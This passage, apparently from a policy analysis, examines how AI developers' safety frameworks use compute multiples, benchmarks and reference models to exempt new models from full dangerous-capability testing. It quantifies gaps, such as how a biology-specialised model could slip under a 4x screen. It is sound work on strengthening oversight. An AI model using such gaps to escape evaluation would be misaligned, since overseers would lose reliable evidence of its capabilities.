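Anthropic applied the exemption in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1. The company reported that the model was not notably more capable than Claude Opus 4 under either condition, and it ran a smaller set of automated tests voluntarily. Because Claude Opus 4 already had ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic kept for Opus 4.1, the comparison only had to show that the new model was below the next threshold up, rather than CBRN-3 itself. That higher threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes and was presumably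 further away.

### Comparison with a known model

Version 2.2 also used effective compute to limit training. If Anthropic found that a model needed ASL-3 security but could not put it in place immediately, it could not train any other model with "comparable or greater capabilities" until the security was ready. A footnote defined that phrase as 1x or more of the first model's effective compute. Anthropic would monitor new models during pretraining and pause any that reached the first model's level.

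Here, reaching 1x is a reason to treat the new model as dangerous. This is a more cautious use of an uncertain measure than an exemption, because a mistake would delay a harmless model, while a mistaken exemption could put a dangerous model on the market.

The rule still has a gap just below 1x. A model at 0.95x could continue training without ASL-3 security, even though it might be as dangerous as the known model. With Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent, a 1 percent error in reducible loss is enough to move an estimate from 1.15x to 0.95x. Anthropic left no allowance for error, whereas a cautious rule would have paused training some way below the known model's level.

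A comparison with another model can also be evidence that a model is below a threshold. The 2025 framework from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, contains the strongest version of this rule. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model, and an evaluation has found that the other model is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too.

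Unlike Anthropic's exemption, this inference requires no assumption about how much more dangerous a model becomes as effective compute grows, because the new model must be weaker than the one it is compared with. But it does assume that the benchmarks track the dangerous capability, and a model with a low general score can still be unusually strong in one field, such as virology. G42 also has to trust another company's tests, which it may know only from a published summary. The rule suits a developer that is some way behind the leaders and cannot afford a full testing programme of its own. The company with the most capable model cannot use it, because there is no stronger model to compare with.

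Magic, an American start-up that makes coding models, used a public coding benchmark instead of a reference model. Under its 2024 policy, it would begin full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50 percent. Anyone can check a rule like this, but it assumes that coding ability rises before, or along with, every dangerous ability the company worries about. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons.

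### Google's move from multiples to judgement

Google replaced its 6x interval in version 2.0 with a plan to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models regularly", along with any of them that seemed to show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It kept a safety buffer, so the early warning evaluations still had to trigger an alert before a model could reach a threshold between rounds. Google said it might test more often, or lower the alert level, if progress was too fast for the existing buffer. But without a stated interval, outsiders can no longer work out how large the buffer needs to be. Google's description of the new schedule gives no reason for the change.

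Version 3.0, from September 2025, gave more detail on when a model needs another assessment. Google would assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions only if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It would look for such changes with general evaluations, including automated benchmarks of coding, reasoning and work in several languages. Google reasoned that a material change in capability may undermine the earlier justification for considering the risks acceptable.

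In April 2026, version 3.1 made that reasoning part of the test. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it has a material increase in capability and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine the justification. This is a narrower rule than the one in 3.0, under which a material increase was enough. Google describes the comparison as follows:

1. When a post-training run ends, staff compare the resulting checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment.
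2. They consider its provenance, size, modality (whether it handles text, images, sound and so on) and scores on general benchmarks.
3. If they find a material change, they decide whether it could affect the case for accepting the risk. They may run a lighter version of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the threshold.

Google's exemption now covers different models from those Anthropic's rule covered. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A frontier model from a new run gets a full assessment before its first release, even if it is only slightly more capable than the old one. The exceptions are some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Anthropic's rule could exempt a slightly more capable model from a new run if it was below 4x and the six months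 had not run out.

Google's exemption instead applies to models that have changed through post-training, which Anthropic's 4x measure left out. This seems safer, because Google at least looks at the finished model before deciding whether to exempt it.

Google's rule also has drawbacks. Google has not published a definition of "material", so two careful people at the company could disagree about the same model, and outsiders could not tell whether the rule had been applied consistently. General benchmarks may also miss an improvement confined to biology. The lighter early warning tests would help with this, but Google says only that it "may" run them. To decide whether an increase could undermine the safety justification, staff also have to judge how close the model is to a threshold, which the full assessment is meant to determine.

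### OpenAI's reliance on automated tests

OpenAI removed its 2x trigger in April 2025. The change log at the end of version 2 lists twelve key changes, some as minor as holding fewer safety drills, but does not mention this one. The new framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI gives these examples:

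- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any AI agent, including one for internal use, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases its weights;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

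OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model that the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores stay below that level, the group can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include testing by human experts or laboratory studies. The process still has two stages, but the first is now a quick test for the dangerous capability itself, whereas the 2x trigger relied on a general measure of progress.

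OpenAI said it needed the new tests because advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up. This is also a good reason to distrust a trigger based on training compute, because a model that becomes much more capable with little extra training may never reach 2x. OpenAI did not make this argument against its own 2x rule, so it may have had other reasons for removing it.

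Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is weaker than the beta on testing during development. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training. Under version 2, it tests a model during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This makes the forecasts much more important for models that exist only inside the company.

A footnote to version 2 covers smaller and cheaper models, which developers often make by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) or quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory). OpenAI says that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one that was below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the new model's capabilities have increased significantly.

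For quantisation this is a strong argument, since storing the same weights less precisely should not give a model new abilities. It is also fairly safe for distillation if the small model learns only from the large one. It is weak for fine-tuning, which is meant to make a model better at something. The footnote does not distinguish between the three. It also leaves open who would notice a significant increase, and how, if the company had not tested the new model.

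In practice, OpenAI has tested at least some of its smaller models directly. The first release under version 2 consisted of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. According to their system card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evaluation results and found both models below the High threshold in all three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had trained both with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so a comparison of pretraining compute would have missed much of what was new about them.

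### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic kept its numerical margin the longest. Version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the 4x exemption. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Each report discusses what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use if those models could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, and always if the company uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the test is whether a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for this.

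Anthropic's old policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The main reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that it had come to think the world might end up less safe if it paused alone while less careful developers carried on. This reason is unrelated to measurement. The rewrite therefore separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

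A second reason applies more directly to the margin. Anthropic said that AI was developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It would instead require a strong argument for safety and leave open how a developer made it. This approach avoids prescribing details such as a fixed multiple of 4x. Anthropic admitted that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggested that outside bodies should judge the arguments, ideally under government regulation.

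In a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic notes that a developer might provide one such analysis for a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one. A smaller model could then go without its own analysis, but the developer would have to explain why the existing one applied to it. Under version 2.2, a multiple below 4x and a date within six months were enough without this explanation.

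Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when it published version 3.4. That version still uses effective compute, but to describe the speed of progress. One threshold concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, for an "effective scaleup" of 9x. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or 81x. The company evidently still finds the concept useful for discussing progress across the industry, where a 50 percent error matters much less than it does when deciding whether one model is above or below 4x.

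### What the law allows

Most of these developers now also have to satisfy regulators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It includes a formal version of the comparison with a cleared model. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, if three things are true:

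- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

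The Code is much stricter than the 4x exemption was. It allows small differences between the models, but a new model clearly more capable than the reference does not qualify. A model with 3x the effective compute of its predecessor would normally score higher on good benchmarks and so fail the second condition. The Code also requires the developer to consider differences that benchmarks do not show. Its weakest point is the reference model, which may never have been thoroughly assessed if it was already on sale when the Code appeared.

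California's Senate Bill 53 has no equivalent provision. It requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define a substantial modification by a multiple of compute or a benchmark score, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. This may be why Google describes its comparison in version 3.1 as determining "whether a substantial modification has been made". The law does use raw training compute to define which models it covers, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that includes later fine-tuning.

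OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it uses the legal compute limits to decide which models are in scope. Every model in scope goes through the automated evaluations before release, however small the step up from its predecessor. OpenAI says some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, and that it has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out.

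## The argument from a compute margin to missing capability

A developer that skips full testing because a new model is within the margin has little direct evidence of what that model can do. To conclude that the model is below a threshold such as CBRN-3, it needs an argument like this:

1. The baseline model is below the capability threshold by at least the safety buffer.
2. The developer has measured the new model's effective compute correctly, and the result is within the margin.
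3. The dangerous capability rises with effective compute along the same curve for both models.
4. Nothing that anyone adds to the new model after the measurement uses up the rest of the buffer.

So the new model is below the threshold.

These premises combine into one inequality. Let $B$ be the buffer and $K$ the new model's measured effective compute as a multiple of the baseline's. Let $e$ be the factor by which the true multiple exceeds the measured one. Let $p$ be the compute-equivalent gain from later additions, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. The new model is below the threshold if

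$$K \times e \times p < B$$

Premise 1 fails if testers missed something in the baseline, premise 2 fails if the effective-compute estimate leaves out better algorithms, and premise 4 fails if fine-tuning, tools or longer reasoning make the finished model much stronger. Premise 3 lets a developer put all these quantities on one scale. If the two models are on different curves, a 3x difference in effective compute is weak evidence of how much they differ in danger.

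### Models behind the baseline and models ahead of it

The argument is much easier to make when the new model has less effective compute than the baseline. The baseline still has to be below the threshold, but it doesn't matter how far below. The developer needs to know only which model has more effective compute. The shape of the curve relating the dangerous capability to effective compute doesn't matter either, as long as the capability never falls as effective compute rises. A typical case is a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model, trained on the same data in the same way.

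A model that is ahead of the baseline but within the margin is probably more capable than any model the developer has tested. The developer needs to know how quickly the dangerous capability grows and how far the baseline is from the threshold in effective compute, but test results are not expressed in those units. Suppose a baseline answers 40 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, and experts would start to worry at 70 percent. To describe that gap as 6x effective compute, the developer must know how fast the score rises with effective compute over a range where it has not yet built any models. The size of the buffer in premise 1 therefore depends on the curve in premise 3.

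Anthropic had little basis for that estimate in 2023. In its first policy, it aimed for a 6x buffer but also said it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" beyond Claude 2, its best model at the time, before a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

### The buffer arithmetic

Dividing the buffer by the margin gives the room left for measurement error and later improvements. Anthropic's first policy, with a 6x buffer and tests at every 4x increase in effective compute, leaves 1.5x in the worst case, where the baseline is exactly 6x below the threshold and a later model is just under 4x ahead of the baseline.

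Post-training improvements between tests use up most of the 1.5x margin. Anthropic informally estimates that they increase effective compute 3x a year, which is about 1.3x over the three months between its scheduled tests. That leaves 1.14x for measurement error. With the 2020 scaling exponent, measuring the reducible loss 1 percent too high underestimates effective compute by a factor of about 1.2. A model measured at 4x would then be at 4 × 1.32 × 1.22, or about 6.4x, which is past the threshold.

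Anthropic's later exemption allowed six months of post-training improvements instead of three. If the 6x buffer still applied, a model at the limit of both conditions would reach 6.9x even with perfect measurement.

Google's first framework left no room between its buffer and its testing interval, which were both 6x. Google also treated the two parts of its buffer, 6x in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning, as alternatives. A model that had only just avoided triggering the early warning evaluations would reach the threshold with either 6x more effective compute or three more months of fine-tuning. If the two kinds of progress multiply, half of each would be enough, or about 2.4x more effective compute plus six weeks of fine-tuning. Neither amount would have prompted new tests. A developer normally makes both kinds of progress at once, so it would need a single buffer that covers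 both.

All these cases start from a baseline at the edge of the buffer. If the baseline were 100x below the threshold, a 4x step would leave 25x for everything else, and the inference would be very safe. A fixed margin therefore becomes less reliable as models approach the threshold.

### What a factor of four buys

METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a sense of how much capability these factors represent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a version of premise 3 in which the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

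They tested part of this assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer kept its training methods nearly constant and varied the compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. This rose to 95 percent when they corrected for models whose compute was badly split between size and data. The slope was about 0.454, so 4x the compute multiplies the time horizon by $4^{0.454}$, or about 1.9.

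The evidence is thin because there are only 30 data points and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. The line also seemed to flatten at the top. But the result is close to the 2.4x implied by Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

These gains can also be expressed in months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The table applies that pace to the three margins companies have used.

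| Increase in effective compute | Growth in task length, from Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in task length, from Ho and colleagues | Equivalent progress by the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 2 to 3 months |
| 4x | 1.9x | 2.4x | 4 to 5 months |
| 6x | 2.3x | 3.0x | 5 to 7 months |

A model at the 4x limit can therefore do software tasks about twice as long as those the baseline can do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 4x is roughly six points, similar to the gap between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released four months later. The spare 1.5x in Anthropic's buffer equalled five to seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. These figures apply to general ability and software work, but skill in biology could grow faster or slower.

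A much smaller step can matter if the baseline is already close to a threshold. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 and Claude Opus 4, released three months later, at 143.0. That gap corresponds to about 1.3x in effective compute, though the uncertainty in the two scores allows anything from no gap to about 3x. On this measure, Opus 4 was within a 4x margin. Yet it was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3, which the company learned by running the full tests. Anthropic may have been overcautious, and Epoch's index includes post-training, which Anthropic's own measure left out. Still, the case shows that a small gain in general capability can be enough for a developer to lose confidence that a model is below the threshold.

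### Smooth and sudden gains

The table assumes that capability grows smoothly. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps resulted from the scoring. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps and the test gives credit only for getting all ten right. If accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80 to 95 percent, the score jumps from 11 to 60 percent.

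Schaeffer's point helps with forecasting, because researchers can track accuracy on single steps and anticipate improvement on the whole task. It gives less reassurance about safety, because some dangerous tasks really are all-or-nothing. A ten-step attack that fails at the last step still fails, so an attacker may suddenly succeed once the model becomes slightly more reliable at every step.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the mechanism for long tasks. If a task has $n$ independent steps and the model fails each one with probability $\epsilon$, it completes the whole task with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The longest task that it can complete with a fixed probability $q$ is then

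$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\epsilon}$$

Halving the error rate on each step doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If this process explains the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found, 4x the effective compute cuts the error rate on each step by about 47 percent. The success rate on a task would then rise from 10 percent for the baseline model to 29 percent for the new one, or from 1 percent to 9 percent.

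The change from 1 to 9 percent would be easy to miss without testing the new model. In 20 attempts, the baseline has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the new model has an 83 percent chance. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and models can notice and correct their mistakes.

Some jumps in capability remain even with better scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, some models learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, while others almost completely failed. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure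 of error. The chance that a model learned the skill rose gradually with size, but each model either had the skill or lacked it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it at random 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others did not. A model three times as large learned to do so every time.

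The timing also varies from one training run to another. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, at different points in training. The skill appeared abruptly, as a few attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text) developed a useful pattern. When the researchers copied those patterns into the checkpoint saved just before the skill appeared, it gained most of the skill. A model that fails a test completely can therefore be very close to passing it.

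These results are a problem even for a new model with the same effective compute as the baseline, because the baseline may have failed to learn a skill by chance. But the experiments used narrow tasks and models far smaller than those that safety frameworks cover. Helping someone make a weapon takes many skills, and if a model gains them at different times, its overall ability may grow fairly smoothly. The danger of a sudden change is greatest when a model lacks only one of the skills it needs.

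### How well compute predicts specific tasks

Smooth growth is not always a safe assumption. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over at least part of the range.

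Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were designed. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and offered more answer choices. On a reading test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Better experiments might therefore find more than 39 percent of tasks predictable. A developer relying on a curve for virology still has to show that virology is one of the predictable tasks.

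Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of open models. For each benchmark, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute stay below. They then checked whether a ceiling fitted to older models also held for newer ones.

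The ceiling held well on four benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions, where the share of newer models below it was within two percentage points of the expected 98 percent. This is encouraging for CBRN-3, which depends partly on scientific knowledge. On mathematics, however, newer models scored higher than older ones at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues also found that post-training added little on a knowledge-heavy benchmark but a lot on mathematics and on following instructions. Premise 3 therefore looks safer for a model's knowledge than for its reasoning.

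Even a stable ceiling has limited value for judging a single model. By design, about 2 percent of models score above it, and an error of two percentage points could double that share. Those models are also the most important ones for a safety test to catch.

Outsiders have less evidence about how compute relates to performance for agents. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts scores on agent benchmarks partly from release dates, because companies do not publish the training compute of their best models. Only the companies could check this link, using their own records.

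### Models trained on different data

Premise 3 also requires both models to be on the same curve, which depends mainly on their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one set of text relates to its loss on other text and on specific tasks. The pretraining data determined the relationship. Model size, training settings, tokenisation and even large changes in architecture generally had little effect.

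*Small-Scale Experiments* takes this to mean that two models with the same data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if nobody could have predicted those capabilities. This is good support for clearing a new model whose loss is no better than the baseline's. It is weaker support for clearing a model with 3x the effective compute, because no tested model has reached that model's loss, and the correspondence between loss and capabilities does not show what a model can do at that loss.

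Comparing the losses of models trained on different data can be misleading, because the result can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on the test when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on computer code.

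A small model specialised in biology or hacking is the hardest case for the rule. Suppose a developer measures effective compute on a mix of text that is 5 percent biology, and the baseline model has the same reducible loss on every part of the mix. The developer then trains a new model with much more biology data, which cuts the reducible loss on biology by 20 percent and leaves the rest unchanged. The average reducible loss falls by 1 percent. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.15, the new model's effective compute is 1.07x the baseline's on the whole mix but 4.4x on biology alone. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, the figures are 1.2x and 87x. Under a 4x rule, the developer would skip full testing of a model that had improved greatly in the one field that matters for CBRN-3.

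The specialised model could even have less general effective compute than the baseline, so it would look like the easy case. For example, Epoch AI's index gives DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for writing code, a score of 96. Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released on the same day in 2023, scores 117. At six points for every 4x in effective compute, the gap would correspond to a factor of about 140. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". A developer that compared the two models on this index would learn very little about which was better at finding software flaws.

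A larger share of biology in the mix would help. The developer also knows what it trained the model on, so it could limit the exemption to models whose training data closely resemble the baseline's. That would exclude the specialised model before anyone measured its loss.

### The case for the rule as a screen

Defenders of the rule can accept most of these objections and still call it a sensible way to decide which models to test. Developers already measure loss during training, so comparing it with the baseline takes almost no extra work, while a full assessment takes about a month. Anthropic's first policy used the same logic within the tests by allowing staff, for some risks, to start with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and run the more thorough evaluation only if the model did well.

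General ability is also a reasonable guide to many specific skills. The single capability number that Ho and colleagues gave each model explained, on average, 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. They also cite an analysis by Burnham in which two factors accounted for most of the differences between models, general ability and a second factor that distinguished models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

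A screen that accurate would usually pick out the models most worth testing. Most of a developer's new models are also general, and trained on data similar to the last model's, so cases like the specialised counterexample may be rare. But with a figure of 71 to 81 percent, a model could still be much better at one skill than its general score suggests. This matters more if models that pass the screen are never tested than if the screen only decides which models are tested first.

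Anthropic also had ways to correct the screen. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment because of something the number didn't reflect, such as a team having added a large biology dataset. Version 1.0 also required staff to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, and a worrying forecast would be a good reason to look more closely.

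These corrections depend on somebody suspecting a problem. If the data team doesn't realise that a new dataset matters, the officer has no reason to overrule a result of 1.07x. A short quiz in each dangerous field, given to every new model whatever its effective compute, could catch a large gain in biology knowledge even if nobody suspected one.

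## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much raw compute to train as GPT-3 (2020), yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho makes this comparison in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and estimates that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year over that period. Premise 2 of the argument, that the developer has measured effective compute correctly, depends on counting such gains.

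Some of the gain comes from architecture, the design of the network. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers replaced them and can directly use any earlier part of the text. In a newer design, the mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so a large model takes less compute to train. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reaches the same loss in fewer steps. A model also learns more from each token when the developer has filtered junk and duplicates out of the data.

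### How each estimate treats a gain

Raw compute doesn't count these gains, and an input-based estimate includes them only through the efficiency factor, which is often a guess. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5x in hardware, 2.5x in spending and 3x in algorithms to get about 11x a year in effective compute. It also cites an estimate of 6x for algorithms, which would double the yearly figure. After two years, the two calculations would differ by a factor of four, as much as Anthropic's whole margin.

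Even an accurate average rate of efficiency gains may not fit a particular model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After controlling for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread probably reflects fine-tuning and specialisation.

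A performance-based estimate records a gain only if the test data reflect it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on public text collections from different years and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes biomedical papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and far smaller set of web pages. Patel and Han suspect that little of the specialist material helps with ordinary English questions, though they expect the Pile to do better at larger scales. On a test like theirs, adding a library of biomedical papers would look like a loss of efficiency, however much it mattered for CBRN-3.

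### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency is 3x a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text and estimated how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. The 2.8x in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy matches this central estimate.

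In an article for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that the results could be far off because the study treated all developers' methods at a given date as equally good. The study also could not show which innovations produced the gain of about 22,000x over the whole period.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much individual innovations improved training efficiency. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

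Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its efficiency advantage grew from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352x gain. Following the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size and data multiplied this by 3.7, and everything else by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The extrapolation extends to more than 100,000 times the compute of their largest LSTM runs, and they did not test improvements in data.

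Patel and Han combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and found that newer data had made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The joint gain was 1.57x a year, well below the usual estimate of 3x. They trained with at most $10^{19}$ operations, too few to benefit from changes that help mainly at large scale, and they left out synthetic data and better tokenisation.

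Studies of released models give higher figures. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the field raised algorithmic efficiency 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. Using their 2025 benchmark scale, Ho and colleagues estimated 6x a year for the most capable models. Their range was 1x to 50x, largely because the slope between capability and compute is uncertain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

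*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. That minimum fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. But the individual rates ranged from 2x to about 30,000x, and leaving out two models cut the average to 44x. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimates 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

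Scher calls this catch-up progress, the rate at which later developers reduce the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability. These developers know that level is achievable, and they can often train on text from the model that reached it first. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute when the model runs. A company building its most capable model yet has no stronger model to copy, so its methods probably improve more slowly than the catch-up rate.

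Two researchers have tried to combine the evidence. In February 2026, Ho estimated in an article for Epoch AI that efficiency improves around 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. In October, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight went to an estimate of about 3x a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which is based on the falling price of running models. Tadepalli was estimating the efficiency of running models, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to training.

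The estimated rate of algorithmic efficiency gains depends on what is measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x. The lower estimates are more relevant to a margin that uses pretraining loss, as Anthropic's did.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer keeps raw compute constant and its methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year. It uses up a margin $M$ after

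$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln M}{\ln g}\ \text{months}$$

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a 4x margin lasts about 15 months and a 6x margin about 20. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | 4x margin lasts | 6x margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models | 1.57x | 37 months | 48 months |
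| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | 22 months | 29 months |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5x | 18 months | 23 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models | 3x | 15 months | 20 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores of released models | 3.5x | 13 months | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | General capability of the best models | 6x | 9 months | 12 months |
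| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10x | 7 months | 9 months |
| Scher | Least compute to reach a given score | 16x to 60x | 4 to 6 months | 5 to 8 months |

Developers seldom keep raw compute constant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year. Combined with a 3x annual gain from better methods, effective compute grows about 15x a year, which uses up a 4x margin in about six months and a 6x margin in about eight.

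Anthropic's exemption also ended after six months, regardless of the measurement. If raw compute stayed constant, efficiency would have had to improve by more than 16x a year to reach 4x sooner. On most of these estimates, the time limit would therefore have applied first, at least for a developer that was not also training larger models.

Efficiency gains come unevenly, so a steady yearly rate can mislead. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the smaller changes raised efficiency only 2.6x over eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. At that pace, a 4x margin would last 16 years. The Chinchilla advice raised efficiency 3.7x by itself, so a developer that adopted it in a single new model would have used up almost all of a 4x margin.

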